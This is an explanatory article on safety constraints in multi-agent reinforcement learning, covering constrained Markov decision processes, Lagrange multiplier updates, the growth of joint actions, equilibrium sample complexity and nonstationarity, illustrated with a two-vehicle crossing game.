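# Safety constraints in multi-agent reinforcement learning: joint actions, nonstationarity and exploitation by other agents

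## What is a safety constraint when several agents learn at once?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the multi-agent case, a safety constraint is a limit on harm, such as a cap on how often a vehicle collides, that an agent must respect while other agents act and learn in the same environment. The theory of such limits is fairly mature for a single agent, and Eitan Altman's 1999 book gave it its standard form. The theory for several agents is much younger. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, still describe it as a field with many open problems, although most of the intended uses (road traffic, drone swarms, teams of robots) involve more than one agent.

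### One agent and one limit

At each step the agent observes a state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment returns a reward, which is a number, and moves to a new state, usually with some randomness. If the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, the model is a Markov decision process. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for picking an action in each state. It is often a probability distribution, such as "brake with probability 0.9, otherwise keep going". A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, in which a discount factor γ usually makes later rewards count a little less.

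The agent does not know in advance what its actions lead to, so it has to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best. Exploring can be unsafe because the agent may not know that an action is dangerous until it tries it. For example, a vehicle that has never pulled out in front of oncoming traffic has no data on what happens when it does.

The obvious way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward. But a penalty is a rate of exchange, and a large enough gain in speed will then pay for a collision. Kushwaha and colleagues add that someone has to tune the weight on the penalty, and that no particular weight guarantees an acceptable amount of harm. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two quantities apart. Alongside the reward r there is a cost c, which records harm at each step, and a limit d on how much of it is allowed. The problem becomes:

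maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here E is the expected value when the agent follows its policy, and the sums are over the steps t. If the cost is 1 for a collision that ends the episode and 0 otherwise, the left-hand side of the constraint is the probability of a collision, apart from discounting.

The best policy under such a constraint may have to randomise, which is not necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process. For example, a vehicle reaches a blind bend once per trip. Driving fast earns a reward of 10 and leads to a collision in 0.002 of trips, while driving slowly earns 6 and never leads to one. If the constraint limits collisions to 0.001 of trips, the vehicle cannot always drive fast, but it can do better than always driving slowly. Choosing its speed by a fair coin toss on each trip gives a collision rate of exactly 0.001 and an average reward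 of 8, the highest possible within the limit.

Optimal policies generally need little randomising, for a reason that comes from linear programming. If a policy is described by how often it uses each action in each state, total reward and total cost are both linear in those frequencies. Finding the best policy is then a linear program with one bookkeeping equation per state and one inequality for the limit. Such a program always has an optimal solution with no more non-zero entries than constraints, so a single limit requires at most one action beyond the one per state. Geibel and Wysotzki, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), report a matching theorem by Feinberg and Shwartz that with one constraint, a fixed starting state and equal discount factors, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions. With L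 constraints, the number of such states can rise to L, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a text on stochastic approximation.

Engineers do not always want a randomised policy. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Efficient methods can find the best randomised policy, but finding the best deterministic one, which rules out chance, is NP-hard. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The paper's own algorithm finds a deterministic policy that is close to the best.

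### The Lagrange multiplier

Most practical methods turn the constrained problem back into an ordinary one with an adjustable penalty. The learner maximises r − λc, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the weight on cost. After each round of learning it measures the expected total cost of its current policy and updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(cost − d))

The step size β sets how fast the weight λ changes. λ rises when cost exceeds the limit, which penalizes harm more heavily, and falls when cost is below the limit, but never below zero. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret this multiplier as a penalty for violating the constraint.

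At the blind bend, driving fast is worth 10 − 0.002λ to the learner and driving slowly is worth 6, so the two are equal at λ = 2,000. Suppose that λ starts at 0 and β is 100,000. The vehicle then drives fast and collides at twice the permitted rate, so each update adds 100 to λ, which reaches 2,000 after twenty updates. Above 2,000, driving slowly is better. The vehicle stops colliding, and each update subtracts 100 from λ until driving fast is better again. λ stays near the right value, but the policy keeps switching between the two actions. Even at exactly 2,000, both actions are worth the same, so the penalty gives the learner no reason to prefer the fair coin to any other mixture.

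Real learners change their policies more gradually than this, but they can still break the limit while λ is too low, and the method tends to oscillate. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the instability as widely recognised even with only one multiplier. One remedy borrows the PID controller from engineering, which responds to the error's current size and trend as well as its accumulated total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating the disturbances acting on the cost, and its method includes the classic update and the PID version as special cases. Its tests were only in simulation.

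For one agent, under mild conditions, the best multiplier provably recovers the best reward that any policy within the limit can reach, a property called strong duality. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023) proved in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* that this property can fail with as few as two agents when they pick their actions independently.

### Average, hard and worst-case constraints

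"Collisions must stay below the limit" can mean several things, and a guarantee for one meaning may be useless for another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations of safety constraints for a single agent.

An average constraint, the kind used so far, limits the expected total cost, so single episodes may exceed the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example. An agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, as often as it likes before it goes right. If total damage must stay within 5 with probability one, the best policy goes left five times and then right, and every episode ends with damage of exactly 5. If only the average must stay within a limit c, the best policy that does not depend on past damage goes left with probability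 c/(1 + c) at each step. For c = 5 that probability is 5/6, and the policy has the same average damage and average reward as the first one. But a sixth of its episodes end with no damage, and about 13% end with more than 10, twice the limit.

Some researchers instead limit the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state. This probability is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a cap on the expected number also caps the probability at the same value. The reverse does not hold, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the two formulations are not equivalent. For example, a robot that falls in one episode out of a thousand and then lies on the floor for a hundred steps has a failure probability of 0.001 but an expected 0.1 unsafe steps per episode.

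A hard constraint has to hold at every step. In the notation of Wachi and colleagues, c(s, a) must stay within its threshold with probability 1 at each step of the episode. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a minimum distance between vehicles and torque limits on robot joints, which can ruin the hardware if exceeded even once. Trial-and-error learning is poorly suited to such constraints, so designers usually enforce them from outside the policy. They use a shield, which replaces dangerous actions before they take effect, or a control barrier function, which identifies the controls that keep the system in a safe region.

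For agent i, a worst-case constraint requires the expected cost to stay within d for all possible policies π₋ᵢ of the other agents, not just their current ones.

Hard and worst-case are separate properties of a constraint, although people often treat them as the same. If a vehicle never collides provided that cross traffic obeys the red light, it satisfies a hard constraint that depends on an assumption about others. A vehicle that keeps its collision rate under 0.001 against any driver satisfies a worst-case constraint, but that constraint only limits an average. A designer can ask for both properties, but Kushwaha and colleagues observe that when others behave recklessly, an agent may be unable to guarantee its own safety without giving up a great deal of reward.

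### From one agent to many

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to N agents that share a state. At each step every agent picks an action, and the next state and each agent's reward depend on the full joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N). Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023) conclude in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the environment is therefore no longer Markovian from any single agent's standpoint, because the probabilities of what happens next depend on the other agents' policies as well as on the present state and the agent's own action. Adding costs cᵢ(s, a) and limits dᵢ gives a constrained Markov game.

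What counts as a solution depends on how the agents' rewards are related. In a team, all agents receive the same reward. Two rivals may be in a zero-sum game, where one gains exactly what the other loses. Most traffic is mixed, because drivers share an interest in avoiding a crash but compete over who goes first. Kushwaha and colleagues note that most existing work on safe multi-agent learning deals with teams. For a team, "the best policy within the limits" still has a clear meaning. Agents with separate rewards need an equilibrium instead, which is a set of policies where no agent can gain by changing its own policy within its constraints.

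Constraints can also be private or coupled. A constraint is private if its cost depends on one agent's behaviour alone, such as a limit on the torque in a robot's own arm, and coupled if the cost depends on the actions of more than one agent. Alatur and colleagues give the example of an intersection, where whether an action causes a collision depends on what the other vehicles do. Under a coupled constraint, the set of policies open to an agent changes with the other agents' behaviour. The same way of driving can satisfy the limit when nearby drivers are careful and violate it when they are careless. In some problems a designer can split a common cost into a sum of private ones and give each agent its share, but Kushwaha and colleagues point out that collision avoidance cannot be split in this way.

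Papers that use the name "constrained Markov game" define the constraint in quite different ways. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) has one reward for the whole team and one cost budget per episode that all agents share responsibility for. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) gives each agent its own reward but keeps a common cost, and leaves the more challenging case of costs that differ between players to future work. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) requires its limits to hold at every step. In *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes*, each player has its own costs and bounds, so one player can be within its limits while another is not. A guarantee proved in one of these models does not automatically carry over to the others.

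### Two vehicles at a crossing

A small game illustrates most of what follows. Vehicles A and B reach a crossing at the same time, and each either goes or yields without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's reward and the second is B's.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this pattern chicken. The vehicles' interests are mixed, because each does best by going while the other yields, but both do worst if both go.

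Only vehicle A has a safety constraint, which allows collisions in at most a fraction d = 0.001 of encounters. The cost is 1 when both vehicles go and 0 otherwise, so if A goes with probability p and B independently goes with probability q, the constraint is pq ≤ 0.001. It is an average constraint, so a single encounter may still end in a crash. It is also coupled, because it depends on B's behaviour through q. B's only reason to avoid a collision is the −10 in the table, which B may weigh against the chance of earning 2. A worst-case version would require pq ≤ 0.001 for every q that B might choose, and a hard version would require that the two vehicles never go at the same time.

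Three difficulties arise once both vehicles learn. The crossing has four joint actions, and each additional vehicle with the same two options doubles that number, so learners can try an ever smaller share of the combinations that might end in a crash. B's exploration and learning change q, and therefore A's collision rate, even if A's policy stays fixed. If B learns, from a published rule or from experience, that A must keep collisions rare, B may be able to get more reward by going and leaving A to yield.

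## Why do joint actions multiply, and what does that do to safety?

Each vehicle added to the crossing doubles the number of joint actions, because each of its two actions can be paired with every combination of the other vehicles' actions. Adding an agent with k actions multiplies the total by k, so n such agents have kⁿ joint actions in each state. With 5 actions each, 10 agents have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions and 20 agents have about 9.5 × 10¹³. If the agents have different numbers of actions, the total is the product of those numbers.

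Adding agents increases the number of joint actions far more than adding actions per agent does. With 10 agents that have 5 actions each, doubling the actions per agent multiplies the number of joint actions by 1,024, while doubling the number of agents multiplies it by almost ten million. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, call this growth the curse of multiagents. They consider even ten agents with ten actions each out of reach for algorithms whose data needs grow with the number of joint actions.

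### Storing, sampling and checking

The growth has three separate costs, and a method that avoids one of them may still face the others.

One problem with the growth in joint actions is storage. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for a single agent, keeps a table with an estimate of future reward for every action in every state. The direct extension to several agents needs an entry for every joint action in every state. At four bytes per entry, that is about 39 megabytes per state for 10 agents with 5 actions each, and about 381 terabytes per state for 20 agents. A neural network can replace the table, since its input only has to list each agent's action and so grows in proportion to the number of agents. But its estimates for joint actions that never came up in training are extrapolations.

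The agents also have to sample the combinations to learn their outcomes. A simulator that ran a million joint actions per second would need about three years to try every combination of the 20 agents' actions once in a single state. If outcomes are partly random, it would have to try each combination more than once.

To enforce a hard constraint, a designer has to check the joint actions and rule out every one that could lead to a forbidden state. Being safe on average is not enough, because one joint action that causes a crash violates the constraint even if the other 9,765,624 are harmless.

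### How many samples an equilibrium takes

Most of the theory is about how many samples agents need to learn an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents pick their actions independently, and no agent can raise its expected reward by changing only its own policy. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium among n players with two actions each takes 2^Ω(n) queries in the worst case, where Ω(n) means the exponent grows at least in proportion to n. Each query gives the exact rewards for one joint action. The bound stays exponential even if a small fraction of the players are allowed to be far from their best response.

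*When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) applies this to reinforcement learning. A game with one state and one step is the simplest kind of Markov game, so no algorithm can learn approximate Nash equilibria in all Markov games from a number of samples polynomial in n.

Some classes of games are easier, including potential games. In a potential game, there is a single function of the joint action that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own reward when only that agent changes its action. The crossing is a potential game if one ignores A's constraint. The function is 0 if both vehicles yield, 1 if exactly one goes and −9 if both go. Song and colleagues give an algorithm that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in the Markov version of potential games. The number of samples it needs grows in proportion to the sum of the agents' action counts, which is 50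 for ten agents with five actions each. Games in which a team shares a common reward belong to this class, because that reward can serve as the function.

Accepting a weaker kind of equilibrium avoids the exponential bound for games in general. A device draws a joint action at random and sends each agent only its own part as an instruction. The draw is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying any of its instructions while the others obey theirs. For example, a traffic light at the crossing meets this condition if it uses a fair coin toss to decide which vehicle gets green and which gets red. The vehicle with the green light gets 2 for going and 1 for yielding, while the vehicle with the red light gets 0 for yielding and −10 for going.

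A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the device and follow its own policy. Suppose A has a third action, going without headlights, which has the same effect on B as going but always earns A 0.1 less, and that A's green light means "go without headlights". A earns 0.95 on average by obeying, against −4 by always going and 0.5 by always yielding, so A cannot gain by ignoring the light. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium, because A gains 0.1 at every green light by switching its headlights on. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one.

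The V-learning algorithm of Jin and colleagues finds both weaker kinds of equilibrium without estimating the value of any joint action. Each agent runs the same procedure separately and does not need to see the others' actions. For each state and each step of the episode, it keeps a single estimate V of the reward still to come and a probability for each of its own actions. When the agent reaches a state, it draws an action from these probabilities and observes the reward r and the next state s′. It then moves V a little towards r + V(s′) plus a bonus. The bonus shrinks as the agent revisits the state, which encourages it to explore states it has rarely visited.

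Finally, the agent passes the outcome to an adversarial bandit algorithm, which adjusts the probabilities. Such algorithms choose repeatedly between fixed options whose payoffs may change arbitrarily between rounds, including when other agents change their behaviour. Over time, they do almost as well as if they had always chosen the best single option in hindsight. If no agent could have done much better with a fixed alternative, the agents' play over the whole of training is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, almost by definition.

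V-learning finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, where H is the length of an episode, S is the number of states, A is the largest number of actions any agent has, and ε is the most an agent may gain by deviating. Finding a correlated equilibrium takes about A times as many. Song and colleagues independently reached the same rate for coarse correlated equilibria. The best earlier method needed about H⁴S²/ε² episodes times the number of joint actions. For example, suppose there are 100 states, episodes last 10 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, and ε = 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, V-learning needs about 50 million episodes for ten agents with five actions each, and the earlier method needs about 10¹⁵. With twenty agents, V-learning still needs about 50 million, while the earlier method needs about 10²².

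Such results require a randomized algorithm. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) reports that any deterministic algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find even an approximate correlated equilibrium.

### What the weaker equilibria give up

A correlated equilibrium needs a common signal. In V-learning, the agents can train without communicating, but someone must send them all the same random seed before they use the result. They then act separately, using the seed to coordinate their random choices. A human driver, or a vehicle from another manufacturer, would not have the seed, and the equilibrium doesn't specify how to behave towards them. A coarse correlated equilibrium also gives agents less reason to comply, because an agent that reconsiders after hearing its instruction may well prefer to do something else, as in the headlights example.

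The learned policy is also awkward to store and run. At each step, it picks at random among policies from different training episodes, and the choice depends on the states visited so far. Each agent must therefore keep its policies from all K episodes. Jin and colleagues recommend this approach when there are many agents but acknowledge that it is wasteful when there are few. With ten agents and five actions each, the stored policies take more room than a full table of joint actions after roughly 195,000 episodes. With twenty agents, this happens after about 950 billion episodes.

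Later work removed the dependence on history. Cui, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, find both kinds of correlated equilibrium with policies that depend only on the current state. Their bound for the coarse kind is H⁶S²A/ε² episodes. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) treats games with too many states for a table, assuming that each agent's values are a linear function of known features. The amount of data needed in that setting grows only with the logarithm of an agent's number of actions.

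None of these guarantees contains a safety constraint, and a game can have safe and unsafe equilibria side by side. The fair traffic light at the crossing never causes a collision. But consider a faulty light that shows green to both vehicles in 1 of 21 encounters, and to exactly one of them, A or B equally often, in the other 20. A vehicle that sees green knows that the other also has green with probability 1/11. Going then earns 10/11 on average, and so does yielding, so neither vehicle can gain by disobeying. This is also a correlated equilibrium, and its collision rate of 4.8% is almost 48 times A's limit. An algorithm that promises to find some correlated equilibrium does not promise to find the safe one. (Equilibria that take the constraints into account are a separate subject, covered under self-interested agents below.)

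In a robust Markov game, each agent plans for the worst case by maximising its reward under the least favourable response of the environment within a given range. Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that all earlier methods with guarantees for such games needed samples in proportion to the number of joint actions (the product of the agents' action counts) or a higher power of it. Those methods set a separate range of responses for every joint action. Shi and colleagues set one for each of an agent's own actions, around the average effect of the other agents' policies, and the number of samples needed then grows with the sum of the action counts.

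However, the number of samples needed grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many samples instead of four. The method also needs a simulator that can return a sample outcome for any state and joint action. The result covers only reward under shifts of limited size, so it doesn't guarantee that a safety constraint will hold whatever the other agents do.

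### An early result about gradients

The same exponential effect appeared in research on training neural networks before most of this theory existed. Policy gradient methods use sampled play to estimate which small change to a policy would raise its expected reward. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the MADDPG algorithm, analyses these estimates in a simple matching game where each of N agents picks action 0 or 1 with equal probability. According to its proposition, the chance that an estimate from a single sample points in the right direction falls as 0.5^N, which is about 1 in 1,000 for ten agents and 1 in a million for twenty.

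The proposition describes a reward for all agents picking the same action, but the proof covers a game that gives a reward only if all of them pick 1. In the game as described, agreeing on 0 is as good as agreeing on 1, so when each agent is equally likely to pick either action, the true gradient is zero and there is no right direction. In the game that the proof covers, the result holds, but any sample in which an agent picks 0 brings no reward, so the gradient estimate is zero and the policies stay as they are rather than moving in the wrong direction. The agents learn only from the rare samples in which all of them pick 1. Lowe and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial and note that the problem is worst where rewards are sparse.

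They addressed this by giving each agent a critic, a network that estimates future reward and takes all agents' actions as input. The critic is needed only during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. In a navigation task without a separate safety constraint, three agents trained this way had 0.209 collisions per episode, compared with 0.375 for agents whose critics took only their own actions as input. With six agents, the figures were 1.366 and 1.585. The reduction in collisions therefore shrank from 44% to 14%, though two team sizes are too few to establish a trend. Some increase in collisions would be expected under any method, because going from three agents to six raises the number of pairs that can collide from 3 to 15.

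### Harmful combinations are rare and do not add up

The waiting problem is worse for safety than for reward. Suppose that exactly one of the 9,765,625 joint actions of ten agents is harmful, and that the agents pick actions uniformly at random. After a million steps, there is a 90% chance that the harmful combination has never come up. In that case, the agents have a perfect safety record, but it does not show which combination to avoid.

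Equilibrium guarantees do not rule out rare, disastrous joint actions. An algorithm such as V-learning needs few samples because it averages over what the other agents do, and a rare disaster barely changes that average. If a joint action occurs once in ten million steps and reduces reward by 1,000, it lowers the average reward by 0.0001 per step, or 0.001 over a ten-step episode. This is far below the permitted error of 1 in the earlier illustration. Agents can therefore be at an approximate equilibrium, and even satisfy a loose average constraint, while violating a hard constraint.

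The crossing shows why designers cannot split a collision cost into private shares. Suppose the cost were the sum of one number for A's action and one for B's. The cost is 0 when neither vehicle goes and 0 when only A goes, so A's going adds nothing. Likewise, B's going adds nothing. The sum would then be 0 when both go, but the true cost is 1.

In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) give each agent a number that is positive when the agent is unsafe. The whole system counts as unsafe if the largest of these numbers, rather than their sum, is positive. For example, if nine drones each have one metre to spare and a tenth is two metres inside a forbidden zone, the numbers add up to −7, which looks safe, but their maximum is 2. Zhang and colleagues also explain that treating all the drones as one large agent and applying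 a single-agent method works in principle, but the number of joint actions keeps it from scaling to large groups.

### Pairs and neighbours

Many harms involve only two agents at a time, which suggests storing costs for pairs. Ten agents form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of actions, so 1,125 entries per state replace 9,765,625. Tables for groups of three are larger but still manageable:

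| Entries per state, 5 actions each | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 50 | 100 |
| Pairs | 1,125 | 4,750 |
| Groups of three | 15,000 | 142,500 |
| All joint actions | 9,765,625 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ |

Game theorists call a game polymatrix if every player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games. Such a game has a short description but can still be hard to solve. Rubinstein reports that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium remains PPAD-complete in polymatrix games, even if each player interacts with only three others. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. For games with a short description, he also cites an algorithm by Goldberg and Roth that needs only polynomially many queries but takes exponential computing time. A compact model can thus remove the need for a very large number of samples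 without making the computation fast.

If the cost is the number of colliding pairs, a pairwise table represents it exactly. If the cost is 1 whenever there is any collision, the table still gives a cautious bound, because the probability of at least one collision is never more than the sum of the pairs' collision probabilities. Ten vehicles form 45 pairs, so they could keep the probability of any collision within 0.001 by limiting each pair's probability to 0.001/45, or about 0.00002, though this will often be stricter than necessary.

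A table of pairwise costs misses harm that occurs only when three agents act together. Suppose three trucks can each drive onto a bridge or wait. The bridge holds two trucks but collapses under three. If engineers test every pair while the third truck waits, all the tests are safe and every entry in the table is 0. The table then predicts a cost of 0 for three trucks together, when the true cost is 1. More data does not solve this, because no pairwise entries give 0 for every one or two trucks and 1 for all three. A designer who already knew about the bridge could assign each pair a cost of 1/3 and treat a total of 1 as a collapse, but the expected cost would then include a third of a collapse every time two trucks crossed safely.

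Another shortcut uses groups larger than pairs, but only among near neighbours. If each agent considers itself and its four nearest neighbours, the group has 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations of actions. Twenty agents then need 62,500 entries per state, and the total grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Graphical games have this structure, with each player's payoff depending on the actions of a few others. Unlike the pairwise table, a local table can represent the bridge if all three trucks count as neighbours.

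The shortcut assumes that agents outside the neighbourhood have no effect on the cost, or an effect small enough to ignore. It also assumes that the number of neighbours stays low, which may fail in dense traffic, where collisions are most likely. Finally, the neighbourhood must be large enough for how far ahead the agent plans. Two vehicles approaching each other, each travelling at 30 metres per second, close a gap of 300 metres in five seconds, so an agent that plans five seconds ahead needs a radius of at least 300 metres. Effects can also pass from neighbour to neighbour, as when one driver brakes and every driver behind has to brake in turn.

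In the model of Zhang and colleagues, each agent can observe and communicate only within a fixed radius, although messages can travel further by passing from agent to agent. An agent's unsafe situations are defined only in terms of the information it gets this way, so a danger missing from that information does not count as a violation. This is reasonable for drones that must not collide, but less suitable for a limit on something that distant agents share, such as the load on a long bridge or the power drawn from a common supply.

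## Why does a satisfied constraint fail when the others explore and learn?

An agent can satisfy a coupled constraint for a long time and then violate it without changing its own policy. Its cost depends on the joint action, but it chooses only its own action. Its expected cost is therefore an average over what the other agents might do, and that average shifts whenever they explore or learn.

### The environment as an average over the other agents

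Let P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) be the probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ when agent i picks aᵢ and the others pick the combination a₋ᵢ. Let π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) be the probability that the others' current policies produce that combination. The probability of reaching s′ that agent i actually faces is

P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where the sum is over all combinations of the others' actions. The expected cost of an action has the same form:

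c̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) cᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

P and cᵢ describe the world and stay the same throughout training. But π₋ᵢ changes whenever another agent changes its policy, and P̄ᵢ and c̄ᵢ generally change with it, which is called nonstationarity. At the crossing, a collision has a cost of 1 and happens when both vehicles go, so A's expected cost for going is q, the probability that B goes.

Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, write an agent's expected reward as the same kind of average. They point out that single-agent algorithms are enough as long as the other agents' policies are fixed, even if those policies are random, because the average is then fixed too and the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Once the others learn, the agent's expected reward can change although its own policy and the rules of the game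 stay the same. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), this invalidates the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms. Expected total cost is the same kind of sum as expected total reward, so a single-agent guarantee that a constraint will hold fails for the same reason.

The process may never settle. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first then switches to rock, and the cycle may continue indefinitely.

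### Exploration, gradual learning and deliberate adaptation

Other agents' behaviour can change for three reasons, and they affect a constraint differently.

Exploration adds random actions to a policy. If nine other agents each explore independently in 5% of steps, the chance that none explores in a given step is 0.95⁹ = 0.63, so at least one explores in 37% of steps. The tenth agent therefore rarely sees all its partners follow their intended policies for more than a few steps in a row.

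Suppose that at the crossing, A has learned to go and B has learned to yield. If B always yields, A never collides. But if B explores by picking an action at random in 5% of encounters, it goes in half of those, or 2.5% of all encounters. A's collision rate is then 0.025, 25 times its limit of 0.001, though A's policy has not changed. To stay within the limit, either A could go in at most 0.001/0.025 = 4% of encounters, or B could explore in at most 0.2% of them.

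Exploration at a constant rate only adds noise, which A can measure and allow for. But designers usually let agents explore a lot early in training, less later on and not at all after deployment. A constraint that A met at one stage may be violated or needlessly strict at another.

Gradual learning changes the policy to which exploration adds noise. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning: A Comprehensive Survey*, stress that this change does not resemble random noise that an agent could easily approximate, because it results from the other agents' own learning. If A goes in 4% of encounters and B's learning raises q from 0.025 to 0.05, A's collision rate doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, though each of B's updates may be too small for A to notice. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call adaptation slow when a policy can change only by a limited amount between rounds, and abrupt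 when an agent may switch to a completely different policy at once.

In deliberate adaptation, an agent responds to A in particular. For example, B may go more often because it has learned that A usually yields. How B changes then depends on A's policy, so past data about B can mislead A when A tries something new.

### How far can the cost drift?

The change in A's cost has an upper bound that shrinks as the other agents' policy changes get smaller. The total variation distance between two policies in a given state is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. Let Dⱼ be the largest such distance, over all states, between agent j's old and new policies. When B moves from never going to going in 2.5% of encounters, its distance is 0.025.

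Imagine two copies of the environment, one with the others' old policies and one with their new ones, and match the random draws so that the two copies agree as often as possible. As long as they have agreed so far, agent j acts differently in the next step with a probability of at most Dⱼ, so the probability that any of the others does is at most the sum ΣDⱼ. One different action may change everything that follows. In the worst case, one copy incurs no further cost while the other incurs the maximum C_max at every step, which adds up to C_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = C_max/(1 − γ). If the copies separate at step t, this difference is discounted by γᵗ. Adding up the possible steps gives

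|change in expected discounted cost| ≤ C_max/(1 − γ)² × ΣDⱼ

In a single encounter at the crossing, where γ = 0 and C_max = 1, the bound is exact if A always goes. The maximum change it allows and the actual change are both 0.025.

The bound soon becomes uninformative over longer horizons. With γ = 0.9, C_max = 1 and nine other agents that each shift by 0.01, the bound is 0.09/0.01 = 9, while the total discounted cost can never exceed 10. We can tighten the calculation because the two copies can separate for the first time only once, but this still leaves a possible change of about 5. The original bound guarantees a change in cost of less than 0.001 only if the nine shifts add up to less than 0.00001. With γ = 0.99 and the same shifts of 0.01, the original bound is 900, while the maximum cost is 100.

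*LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) derives a related bound on how much the remaining agents' expected reward can change when a subset of agents changes policy. It considers subsets because measuring every agent's effect on every other agent becomes impractical as the number of agents grows.

These are worst cases, and most small policy changes do far less harm. But the bound is the same for a 0.01 shift in how often a vehicle changes speed on an empty road and a 0.01 shift in how often it ignores a red light. To get a useful guarantee, a designer needs to know which of the other agents' actions affect the cost, or else control the policy changes themselves, which is possible within a team that coordinates its updates.

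### Old data, slow multipliers and lingering caution

Many learning algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. These samples reflect the other agents' policies when the experience was collected. Suppose A's buffer contains 100,000 encounters in which A went and B always yielded. B then begins to go in 2.5% of encounters. After 10,000 new encounters have replaced a tenth of the buffer, the average cost of going in A's data is 0.0025, a tenth of its true value. Conversely, if the buffer was filled while B explored and B then stops exploring, the average after 10,000 new encounters is still 0.0225, although the true cost is zero.

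Papoudakis and colleagues describe a correction called importance sampling. Foerster and colleagues tested it in the video game StarCraft and got significantly better results on a specific task. It weights each old sample by the probability of the others' recorded actions under their current policies, divided by the probability under their policies at the time. If B went in 2.5% of encounters then and goes in 5% now, each recorded "go" counts double. A must know or estimate both probabilities. The correction also cannot help if B never went while A was filling the buffer, because the buffer then contains no collisions to reweight.

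Deleting old data may not solve the problem. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues note that a penalty in the reward, if it is the only deterrent, discourages unsafe behaviour only while the relevant experience remains in the buffer. An agent that has avoided collisions for long enough can therefore lose the data that taught it to avoid them.

The Lagrange multiplier also lags, because it rises only after costs have exceeded the limit. Suppose A measures its collision rate over 1,000 encounters before each update of its multiplier λ, and uses a step size of 100. At first B always yields, so λ = 0 and A always goes. Then B starts to go in 2.5% of encounters. Going now earns A 1.7 on average and yielding earns 0.975, so A prefers to yield only when 0.025λ is more than 0.725, which requires λ to be above 29. Each update adds 100 × (0.025 − 0.001) = 2.4 to λ, so λ passes 29 after 13 updates. In those 13,000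 encounters, A has about 325 collisions, while its limit allows 13.

If B kept the same policy, λ would hover around 29, and A would go in about one round out of 25. A's long-run collision rate would equal the limit. But if B's policy keeps changing, A may spend much of its time in transitions like the first one.

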